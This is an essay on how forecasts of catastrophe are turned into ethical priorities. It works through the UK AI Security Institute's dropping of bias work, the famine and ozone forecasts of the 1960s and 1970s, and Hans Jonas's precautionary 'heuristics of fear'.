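# Using catastrophic forecasts to set ethical priorities in AI and technology ethics

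## How a forecast of catastrophe becomes an ethical priority

A catastrophic forecast is a claim that a technology or trend will or may cause very large and possibly irreversible harm. Such forecasts have been part of public debate since at least the 1960s, when scientists and popular writers warned of mass famine, and they now strongly influence the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. People who make them often add a priority claim: because the catastrophe may happen, preventing it should get attention, money or legal force before some other ethical concern. That other concern is often a present harm, meaning one that a technology already causes, such as discrimination, fraud or job loss. Philosophers, social scientists and officials disagree about when a forecast justifies this priority and whose forecasts deserve it.

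### One budget and two dangers

Suppose a regulator has money for one new team. The team could check for discrimination in hiring software, which employers use to score and filter job applicants. Or it could test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, would help someone make a weapon or attack a hospital's computers.

The British government faced a version of this choice in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute, a state research body, the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The institute would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in the department covered.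 In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he feared that the change would leave a range of harms to people unaddressed. The two sides also disagreed about whether the institute's focus had changed. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement issued the same day as the letter, Kyle called the security risks the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But according to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, had promised that it would work on all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

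Each programme has evidence behind it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff of about 100 have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and have induced AI systems to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons. These findings show how models behave in tests, but an attack using such weapons is still a forecast.

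The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, found in 2026 that many employers had not fully assessed whether their hiring tools produced biased outcomes. But the ICO's *Key findings* cover potential harms and no actual cases, and in *Recruitment rewired* the regulator says its evidence came from voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". The two teams therefore can't be neatly divided into one that deals with present harm and one that deals with future harm, because the case for auditing also rests partly on inference, and the security programme covers fraud and child abuse, which are happening now.

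### What a priority claim needs besides a forecast

Written out in full, the argument for putting the testing team first has four premises:

1. Without new action, a catastrophe will happen, or will happen with some probability.
2. It would be very bad, by a standard that lets us compare it with other harms.
3. Action now would make it less likely or less severe.
4. The work that this action displaces would do less good.

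Only the first premise is a forecast, and someone who accepts it can still reject the conclusion by denying any of the other premises. The word "probability" in the first premise matters because some arguments start from a mere possibility and then treat it as though it were already on its way. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann named this kind of argument "if and then."

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one has a reliable estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They grant that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would obviously make the matter a top priority for society. This seems like common sense because most readers supply the missing premises themselves, including the premise that people can reduce the risk. If nothing could change the 10% probability, money spent on prevention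 would be wasted, and a regulator would do better to work on something else, such as auditing hiring software.

How bad an outcome is depends on values as well as on the number of victims. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, compare the AI ethics and AI safety research communities, which often disagree about whether present or future harms should take priority. They trace much of this disagreement to different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is, but they also find a difference in values that would remain even if the two communities agreed on that likelihood. The safety agenda is mainly utilitarian and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. The ethics agenda gives extra weight to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two regulators who agree on the probabilities could therefore spend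 the same budget differently without either being wrong about the facts.

Whether action would help is an empirical question, and the evidence may count against either programme. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. More money might help if the enforcement agency has too few investigators, but it would help less if the agency's procedures are at fault. Testing has a similar weakness, since finding a gap in a model's safeguards protects nobody until a developer closes it.

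The premise about displaced work gets the least attention. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists factors that guide the institute's choice of topics: the potential for severe and widespread harm or a threat to national security, the degree to which the most advanced AI worsens the risk, and whether a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver the remedy. These factors cover how bad the outcome is and whether action would help, but not what the same money would do elsewhere. Kyle answered that other programmes were already dealing with bias, so little was lost by the institute's choice. That is a fair answer if those programmes are large enough and can draw on the institute's technical skill, but the letter gives no figures on either.

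### Always first, a larger share, or first in time

"Priority" can mean at least three things, and an argument that supports one may fall well short of another.

Giving catastrophe priority can mean that preventing it always comes first. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the dictionary, where every word beginning with A precedes every word beginning with B. A regulator who followed this rule would pay for a hiring audit only when no further spending could reduce the risk of catastrophe, which in practice is never. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that talk of existential threat often works this way. In Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), a recorded conversation about Véliz's book of that name, Véliz calls it a "Trump card" and gives the example of philosophers who have argued that the danger would justify total surveillance. Véliz replies that the totalitarian state needed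 for this would itself be a mortal danger, because such states tend to murder some of their own people. This reply works against a rule that forbids weighing the harms of prevention, but not against someone who weighs them and still favours spending more on preventing catastrophe.

That person is arguing for spending a larger share of the budget on preventing catastrophe. On this reading, the regulator might put 80% into testing and 20% into audits, and would shift money between them as each programme ran out of easy gains. The claim depends only on a judgement about where the next pound does most good, not on the premise that catastrophe outranks everything else.

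Giving a problem priority in time means dealing with it first. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no one can recall them once strangers have copied them. That gives an official a reason to test the model this month and audit hiring tools next month, even if the official thinks discrimination is just as serious.

Kyle's decision shows how easily one meaning of "priority" can replace the other. Bias gets none of the institute's budget, as it would under an always-first rule, but it keeps some of the whole department's. Which meaning fits depends on whose budget one looks at, and an advocate can defend the modest version while an agency writes the strict one into its remit.

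### The usual grounds for precedence

People who give priority to a forecast catastrophe usually argue that the harm would be large and irreversible, that any remedy would take a long time to prepare, and that others are neglecting the problem. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, is the extreme case of both size and irreversibility, since extinction would leave nobody to learn from the error or compensate the victims.

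A threat also becomes more urgent when the defence against it takes a long time to build. If the defence takes ten years and the threat is eight years away, the defence will be two years late even if work starts now, and a government that waits for proof will delay it further. Neglect also raises a problem's priority, because the first team to work on a problem will probably find more than the fiftieth.

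None of these grounds applies only to future catastrophes. If software keeps a 22-year-old applicant out of work for years, the applicant cannot get those years back. Bristow and colleagues note that both AI communities seem to fear design flaws that will be harder to reverse later, so irreversibility and lead time are also reasons to work on bias early. Whether present harms or future catastrophes are more neglected can also change within a few years, as money and staff move.

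The usual way of combining size with uncertainty is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. With invented figures, and counting only people spared serious harm, the regulator's choice might look like this:

- Hiring audits: 0.9 × 1,000 people = 900
- Misuse testing: 0.001 × 2,000,000 people = 2,000

Testing has the higher expected number of people spared, although it will almost certainly make no difference. The 0.001 is the chance that testing prevents an attack, which is smaller than the chance of an attack. It might come from a 1% chance that someone would otherwise succeed and a 10% chance that testing would stop them. If the second guess were 1% instead, the expected number would fall to 200, well below the figure for audits. The ranking reverses at a probability of 0.00045, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would let a regulator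 determine whether the true probability is above or below that. The calculation also gives every person spared equal weight, whatever burdens they already carry, so it does not settle the dispute about values.

### Four sources of authority

Much depends on who supplies the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with an absurd example. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. Some forecasters ask for more trust than that by claiming privileged knowledge of the future, meaning knowledge gained by means that others lack or cannot check. They usually base this claim on an extrapolated trend, a computer model, a forecasting record or inside access.

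An extrapolated trend is the easiest kind of forecast to inspect, because anyone with the data can check the curve. Kyle's letter cites a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in AI capabilities relevant to national security. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the length of the tasks frontier models could complete alone, in a narrow set of cyber tests, had been doubling every few months. It is an assumption that such a trend will continue, and small differences in its rate have large effects. Doubling every six months gives a sixteenfold increase in two years, while doubling every four months gives a sixty-fourfold increase. The curve also does not measure how much damage these capabilities would cause outside the tests. However, the institute also reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so doubts about extrapolation are not always a reason for less concern.

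To forecast with a computer model, a researcher writes equations that link quantities such as population, farmland and pollution, takes starting values from data, and has a computer calculate the results year by year. This method tracks more interactions than anyone could follow unaided, but the result depends on choices that a casual reader never sees. Outsiders have to trust the modeller unless they have the code, which lets them change an assumption and run the model again.

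A record of past predictions scored against events is good evidence of skill on similar questions, but questions about catastrophes are seldom similar. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay by a writer who normally trusts forecasting platforms, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. Nobody knows whether people who predict the next year well can also predict the next half-century. The essay also cites an analysis in which predictions on the platform Metaculus grew less accurate as the time span lengthened.

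Claims based on inside access are the hardest to check. Staff at an AI company see models before the public does, and government testers see some of what the staff see. The AI Security Institute states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. This is reasonable, since a published method for extracting weapons instructions would be dangerous, but outsiders have to take part of the case on trust.

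Véliz would withhold that trust, arguing that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their own field is going, and that public predictions are more often than not "power plays in disguise", as when an executive who sells AI announces that everyone will soon use it for everything. Such an interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. It is less clear what a company gains by forecasting disaster from its own product, and Bristow and colleagues list this among the questions on which people disagree. Insiders do know about the present, including models that haven't been released yet, so they know something about the next few months but much less about 2050.

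Horner, writing on the ethics of emerging technologies, goes further and defends a radical scepticism towards forecasters in general, for reasons including imperfect information, sudden breaks in a trend, and "revenge effects", in which a technology's side effects undo its benefits. Scepticism this broad is difficult to apply because the regulator still has to spend the money. Funding only the audits is also a bet that the catastrophe is too unlikely or too remote to matter this year.

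### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

Another item on Horner's list is the "Oedipus effect", the influence of a prediction on the thing predicted. Its best-known form is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton named in 1948 and Biggs (2011) describes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. Someone believes something, and acting on that belief makes it true. For example, depositors hear that a sound bank is insolvent and withdraw their savings. Others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails.

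Biggs adds the condition that at least some of those involved must misread what happened and take the outcome as proof that the belief was right from the start. The test is whether the bank would have survived if its depositors had believed it was sound.

Hiring software, which forecasts who will be a good employee, may supply an example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Véliz describes an applicant whom one company's algorithm rates as unemployable. Other companies use much the same algorithm or the same data, so they reject the applicant too, and the applicant's unemployment then seems to confirm the rating. By Biggs's test, the forecast is self-fulfilling if a different score would have led to a job. Forecasts of catastrophe can work the same way. In one of Biggs's examples, a party attacks a rival it believes is aggressive, and the rival, who might otherwise have kept the peace, fights back.

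A self-defeating forecast, by contrast, fails because people heeded it and acted. Merton described the pattern in 1936, and Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* illustrates it with warnings of mass starvation that helped to spur advances in farming, which then made starvation on that scale unlikely. Such forecasts make it hard to judge forecasters by results. When a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster may have been wrong, or people may have heeded a correct warning and prevented the disaster. If the forecast gave the disaster a 10% chance, we should expect it not to happen in nine cases out of ten anyway.

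A forecaster can abuse the fact that warnings sometimes prevent disasters by claiming every quiet year as a success. Testing that claim requires evidence about what would have happened without the warning. It helps to know whether people acted on the warning and addressed the cause it named, whether improvements were already under way, and whether places that ignored it fared worse. Biggs describes how economic historians study bank failures in a similar way. They check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks would have predicted its collapse, and suspect a self-fulfilling panic only where they would not. Likewise, a warning deserves credit for a disaster's absence only to the extent that earlier conditions cannot explain it.

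Anyone asked to give precedence to a catastrophic forecast can therefore ask several questions. What exactly did the forecaster predict, with what probability, and by when? Who could check the claim without trusting the forecaster? Which concern did the forecast displace, and did that concern lose money, legal force or only attention? How did the outcome compare with what would have happened if nobody had listened?

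## Famine and ozone, two forecasts whose outcomes are known

Most forecasts of technological catastrophe concern dates still in the future, but two older ones can be checked. In the late 1960s, several American writers forecast famines that would kill many millions of people in poor countries, but famines did not occur on the scale they expected. In 1974, two chemists forecast that the gas in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The damage did occur, and governments acted in time to stop it from getting much worse.

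### From a forecast of famine to withholding food

William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that population was growing faster than harvests across much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that neither birth control nor better farming could close the gap in time. According to the summary on The PorPor Books Blog, they knew about the high-yield wheat that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug was developing but thought it would not save countries such as India. They believed the only remaining source of relief was surplus American grain, which would not be enough.

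The brothers based their policy for this shortage on triage, an idea from military medicine. *On the Survival of People and Nations* (Partridge, 1980) quotes their passage on it at length. When a field hospital is overwhelmed, doctors treat only the wounded whom immediate treatment would save, and not those who will die whatever anyone does or those who will live without treatment. The Paddocks sorted countries the same way. The World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* noted in 1968 that they would abandon India, Haiti and Egypt as hopeless and leave Libya and Gambia to manage alone. They wrote that feeding the hopeless countries would be "to throw sand in the ocean", and they would instead send the grain to countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia.

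If there is too little grain, somebody has to choose, and choosing by who can be saved is better than first come, first served. But the case for abandoning India also depends on a forecast that as many Indians would starve with American help as without it. That forecast could be self-fulfilling, since a famine in a country refused grain would look like proof that the country was hopeless. Partridge accepted that donors would have to choose, but objected that countries are not like wounded soldiers, because a soldier either lives or dies, while the number of people a country loses depends on how much help arrives. The Paddocks also counted bad leadership among the things that made disaster inevitable, but governments change. Partridge concluded that no country belonged in the hopeless group.

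Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, brought the forecast to a mass audience with *The Population Bomb* (1968). The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, and he appeared more than 20 times on NBC's *The Tonight Show*. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs". In the original edition he predicted this for the 1970s, and in the 1971 revision he extended the period to include the 1980s.

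Much of the argument rested on compound growth. A population growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and the populations of many poor countries were doubling in 20 to 25. Food, roads, power and the supply of doctors would have to double as fast to maintain living standards. Over 40% of people in those countries were under 15, so the number of new parents would soon rise. In 1966, world food output did not grow, while the population rose by 70 million.

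The revised edition forecast at least ten million deaths from starvation in each year of the 1970s. Ehrlich also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year, so the forecast did not require starvation deaths to rise. Events could more clearly refute the book's claim that the world death rate would rise substantially. Ehrlich also conceded that the world's food, if shared equally, would supply just enough calories for everyone, and that rich countries had grain in 1968 that they could not sell. On those facts, hunger came partly from poverty, which slower population growth would not cure by itself. Still, a later chapter endorsed the Paddocks' triage, and the prologue called for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

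The Paddocks thought food aid to India would be useless, but the biologist Garrett Hardin (1974), in *Living on a lifeboat*, thought it would do harm. He imagined a rich country as a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for ten more, and 100 people swimming around it. Taking everyone aboard would sink the boat, and taking even ten would use up its safety margin. Hardin would admit nobody, though he granted that this was unjust.

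The argument against famine relief runs as follows:

1. Without outside help, a population that outgrows its food supply falls back after a bad harvest.
2. Food from abroad prevents the fall, so the population goes on growing from a higher level.
3. The next emergency is therefore larger and needs more food.
4. Eventually no donor can supply enough, and far more people die than would have died at the start.

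Hardin compared food aid to the catch on a ratchet, which lets a wheel turn only one way. His conclusion follows if births stay high when people are better fed. Many demographers expected birth rates to fall as countries grew richer, but Hardin dismissed this as wishful. He admitted that extrapolating current trends was "suspect", but answered that the trends might also change for the worse. The philosopher Hans Jonas later proposed that bad forecasts should count for more than good ones, but this rule would not have settled the matter, because both feeding people and refusing to feed them came with a forecast of mass death.

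Officials and commentators took these ideas seriously. In *The Ethics of Triage* (Religion Online, January 1975), Laurence Simon discussed triage in connection with the World Food Conference and quoted the American agriculture secretary, Earl Butz, as saying "Food is a weapon." Simon replied that the real weapon was the denial of food. According to *'Leave poorest to starve' argued* (The Press, 1975), the historian Geoffrey Barraclough called the idea of abandoning nations "unsavoury rubbish" and pointed out that France had about as much arable land per person as India and still exported food.

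It is harder to show that anyone starved because of the theory. The most likely case is Bangladesh, where the United States withheld food aid during the 1974 famine until the worst had passed. Hossain (2021), in *The geopolitics of bare life in 1970s' Bangladesh*, reports that about 2% of the population died. The official reason for the delay was that Bangladesh had traded with Cuba. Hossain found American officials who mentioned the Paddocks or triage when recalling those years, but concluded only that the theory was part of the "ideological baggage" of the time. The United States had kept India on short, conditional shipments of grain before *Famine 1975!* appeared, so it did not need the book to think of using food as leverage.

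### What happened to food and people

Historians of famine estimate that famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, mainly in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 had killed at least 15 million. Ehrlich also counted the millions of children each year who died of infections after hunger had weakened them, which makes the toll much higher. But the world death rate fell from roughly 12 per thousand people in 1970 to about 9 in 1990.

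Food output rose faster than population. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that the average food supply per person rose from about 2,360 calories a day in the mid-1960s to about 2,800 in the late 1990s. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

The population forecasts were more accurate. Hardin warned that India's 600 million people would become 1.2 billion by 2001 if the growth rate held, and the census that year counted 1.03 billion. The beliefs that such growth must end in famine and that birth rates would stay high proved wrong. Hardin wrote in 1974 that world population growth, then about 2% a year, showed no signs of slowing. The growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, and it is now below 1%.

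Bangladesh also counts against the idea that famine simply means too little food for too many people. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that more grain was available per person in Bangladesh in 1974 than in the years just before. Rural labourers had lost their wages to floods while the price of rice soared, so they could not buy the food that was available. Ehrlich seems to have misread Delhi in a similar way. *The Population Bomb* opens with a taxi ride through a packed slum, which Ehrlich took as a sign of overpopulation. Sunita Narain, who heads an environmental research centre in Delhi, says in Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* that most of the city's new residents had come from elsewhere in India for factory jobs that the government was promoting.

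The dates don't support the claim, made by defenders of the famine forecasts, that the famous books prompted the work that prevented the famines. Borlaug started breeding wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, a year before the Paddocks published. Earlier warnings are more likely to have had this effect. In 1959, a team sponsored by the Ford Foundation told the Indian government that a severe grain shortage was coming by 1966, and recommended fertiliser, credit and advice for farmers. Borlaug also feared population growth, and said in 1970 that the new crops had only bought time.

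In any case, Hardin and the Paddocks can't take credit for averting famine, because the help that averted it was the kind they thought futile or harmful. Hardin considered it "not particularly important" whether the new crops raised food production, since he thought more food would only mean more people.

### A computer model and a population policy

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a different kind of claim from the famine books it is often grouped with. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Dennis Meadows wrote it for the Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, scientists and officials. Their computer model, World3, simulated global population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

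In World3, some factory output goes into building more factories, so industry grows exponentially. As mines run down, extracting what is left takes a growing share of capital. That leaves less for replacing worn-out factories, and eventually they wear out faster than they are replaced. By then farming depends on industry for fertiliser and machinery, so food output falls too. Population keeps rising for a while because age structure and family habits change slowly, and then deaths overtake births.

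In the "standard run", which assumed that the world economy would keep working much as it had up to 1970, industry and food per person peaked early in the 21st century and population some decades later. When the team doubled the stock of resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. In other runs, with early limits on births and investment, the system settled at a steady level. The team said that these curves showed tendencies and were not exact predictions, but concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years.

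*The Limits to Growth* included a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. On that basis, gold would run out by 1981, but the table also gave a figure of 29 years if reserves were five times as large. Critics often say the book predicted that gold would run out by 1981, but it did not.

A group at the University of Sussex made a better criticism in 1973. They reran the model with steady improvements in resource discovery, recycling and pollution control, and found that these could delay the collapse. The result therefore depended heavily on how fast technology would improve, which nobody knew. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner found that data for 1970 to 2000 had followed the standard run fairly closely. But the decline in that run comes after 2000, so the match supports the model's account of growth but provides little evidence about collapse.

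Modelling of this kind had its greatest effect in China. *Just One Child* (2008), by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, traces how this happened. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, Song Jian, a specialist in missile guidance, came across European work in the spirit of the Club of Rome that applied control theory to population. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, and Song treated the birth rate as the thing to steer. His team projected that if women kept having three children each, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. They put the ideal population at 650 to 700 million and calculated that one child per couple was the quickest way towards it.

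Greenhalgh argues that these numbers were influential in large part because missile scientists produced them. Missile scientists had prestige and computers, while the social scientists who favoured gentler policies often worked with calculators or by hand and could not check the missile scientists' results. The social scientists had warned that villagers relied on children for labour and for support in old age. In September 1980 the Communist Party called on its members to have only one child.

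Some scholars give Song less credit because party leaders were already promoting one-child families in 1979. Fertility had also fallen from nearly six children per woman to under three during the 1970s, so the projection of four billion assumed that the decline would stop. In 1983 alone, Chinese authorities sterilised about 20 million people, many of them under pressure. India had sterilised some eight million people in 1976 and 1977, during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), Dorling writes that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies. Sen argued in The New York Review of Books that talk of a population "bomb" leads people to look for emergency solutions, which treat parents as a danger to be disciplined instead of as possible allies in solving a shared problem.

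### The ozone forecast

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974. It concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are useful because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would drift up over decades into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine atoms. The chlorine would then attack ozone in two steps:

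- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to react with ozone again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but other scientists could test each step of the theory. James Lovelock had already found CFCs in air over the Atlantic. Within about three years, scientists using balloons had found that CFCs thinned out at the heights where the theory predicted ultraviolet light would break them up. They had also detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations. The size of the eventual loss was much less certain. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

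The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. Then progress stalled, and use in refrigeration and foam kept growing. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds, which free chlorine much faster than reactions in gas alone. The forecasters had correctly identified CFCs as the cause of ozone loss but badly underestimated the damage over Antarctica.

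In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Researchers had not yet published the measurements that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

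The ozone forecast is also self-defeating, but there is good evidence of what would have happened otherwise. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without any controls and found that it would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The simulation depends on an assumed growth rate for CFC use, but it uses chemistry that scientists have measured in the real atmosphere. No comparable calculation exists for the famine warnings.

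### What people could have known at the time

An official deciding in 1975 whether to act on the ozone forecast did not know that it would come true. But the official could have seen that laboratory experiments and balloon measurements could test parts of the claim within a few years, without waiting for the disaster. The famine forecast also had a mechanism, and its arithmetic was sound. Its weakness was a guess about how quickly farmers would adopt new seeds and parents would choose smaller families. Evidence on the seeds was starting to come in by 1968, and Ehrlich discussed it, but he judged that the new varieties could delay famine by a decade or two at most.

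The harm from acting on a mistaken forecast differed even more. Spray cans accounted for more than half of CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, the world would have given up a convenient gas for some years and could have gone back to it. Acting on the Paddocks' forecast about India, if it was wrong, would have let people starve, which could not be undone. An official who thought both forecasts equally likely would still have had good reason to act on the ozone forecast and not the famine forecast.

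The ozone and famine proposals also differed in who would bear the burden. The first limits on CFCs fell on companies and consumers in rich countries, whose citizens were also at risk of skin cancer. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, figures that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later used to explain why the United States supported the treaty. Poor countries feared losing cheap refrigeration, and the treaty gave them ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to cover their added costs. Under triage, Indians would have died as a result of a decision made by Americans. A forecaster who proposes a precaution that harms only other people has little reason to check whether it is necessary.

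### How often early warnings prove false

Two cases cannot show which kind of forecast is more common. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical essay from 2026, lists a century of predicted disasters, including aerial bombing, overpopulation and nuclear winter, and notes that civilisation has survived them all. But some of those forecasts may have failed because people acted on them. The essay counts replacing CFCs among industrial society's successes, and industry replaced them largely because governments required it.

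The most systematic attempt to count false alarms is a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checked whether regulators had acted against a risk that later evidence showed to be absent or negligible. Only four cases met this definition: the American response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on food irradiation, and the measures against southern leaf blight, a corn disease. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no regulation had followed the warning.

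The people who compiled the lists were looking for false alarms, so it counts strongly against them that most of their examples were not clear ones. This doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because nobody has a sample of all warnings, including the many that everyone has forgotten. The definition of a false alarm also excludes wrong warnings that led to no regulation, so a failed forecast of famine could be left out even if it had changed how governments gave aid. Unresolved cases may still turn out either way, and the agency published the chapter in a report that favours precaution, so a less sympathetic reader might have classified some of them differently. Most of the cases also concern a particular chemical, food or disease, where regulators can study exposure and harm directly, so they are much weaker evidence about forecasts that a whole society will collapse.

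## Hans Jonas's rule that bad forecasts should count for more

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, argued that when experts disagree about whether disaster is coming and humanity's future is at risk, officials should act on the bad forecast, because they cannot wait to see who is right. He defended this rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, scholars generally credit the book with laying the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it.

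### Power that outruns foresight

Jonas starts from a change in what people can do. In *Technology and Responsibility*, an early version of the argument, Jonas (1972) describes older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, as rules for acts whose effects were close in time and place. People could follow them without science and were not blamed for what a well-meant act led to a century later. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and often cannot be reversed, so each generation faces conditions for which earlier experience is little help.

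People with that much power have a duty to find out what it will do. Jonas thought they could never fully meet this duty, because people know more about how to build something than about how to predict its effects. He called this gap "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee", and concluded that this ignorance is itself a reason for restraint.

Jonas proposed a new moral imperative, which in one version reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to governments, because individuals rarely have the power to threaten those conditions, and noted that future people have no lobby. He also admitted that no one is logically required to accept it. A person can, without contradiction, choose happiness for the living even if it means there will be no later generations.

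In the 1979 book, Jonas tried to supply the missing foundation with a theory of nature. He argued that living things have purposes and that it is better for purposes to exist than not. Only human beings can take responsibility for other life, so he thought their first responsibility is to make sure that there are still people to take it. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, is sympathetic but thinks Jonas never showed that the rational metaphysics he needed was possible. Readers can accept the imperative without the metaphysics, though, since most people already believe that human extinction would be terrible.

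### Why Jonas thought a possibility was enough

Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear". A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and fear helps people discover their own values, because they often notice what they care about only when they imagine losing it. People don't naturally fear for strangers who will be born in 200 years, so this fear takes effort. Jonas held that people must first picture the distant harm, using the best available science, and then let themselves be moved by it.

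For this purpose it doesn't matter whether the harm is likely. Jonas's examples in 1972 included giving schoolchildren drugs to make them willing to learn. A reader who recoils from the idea has learned something about the value of self-direction, even if no school ever tries it. But that reader still does not know whether to stop research on the drugs. Dinneen quotes a passage in which Jonas says that knowledge of mere possibilities is enough for finding ethical principles, though not for prediction. To get from there to a rule for decisions, Jonas needed further arguments, and he gave four:

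1. Large ventures have more ways to fail than to succeed. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can afford mistakes, while modern technology takes large steps and cannot.
2. Technologies gather momentum, so people are freer to refuse the first step than any later one.
3. Humanity as it exists is already worth keeping, so there is a great deal to lose.
4. A gambler may stake only what is his own, and nobody owns the existence of humanity.

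The claim about momentum is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, for example, when millions of refrigerators already contained them. The argument about gambling is stronger because it does not depend on any estimate of how technologies usually turn out. Future people cannot consent to the bet, and if it goes wrong they will never exist. Jonas therefore held that no one may gamble with humanity's existence or its "essence", which he thought genetic engineering could threaten. His one exception was that a leader may risk everything to avert the greatest evil, but never to gain an improvement.

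Taken strictly, the ban covers any chance of extinction, however small. This makes it a lexical priority, one that always comes first, and separates Jonas from most of the law his book helped inspire. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Guillaume points out that measures under the precautionary principle are provisional, and officials adjust them as the science improves. Jonas's obligation, by contrast, is absolute, and he expected the uncertainty to remain.

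Jonas was less clear about who should enforce the rule. He doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices it might require. He considered both a well-meaning tyranny and a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell citizens for their own good. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten readers into changing course while they still had a choice. That may be right, but a forecaster who speaks well of useful falsehoods gives people a reason to doubt the forecasts.

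### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that fear of a possible disaster is too weak to move people. He argues that they may know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe what they know. Dupuy (2022) proposes "enlightened doomsaying" as a remedy in *How to Think About Catastrophe*, a translation of his 2002 French book. He says people should regard the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, then look back from it and ask what could have prevented it.

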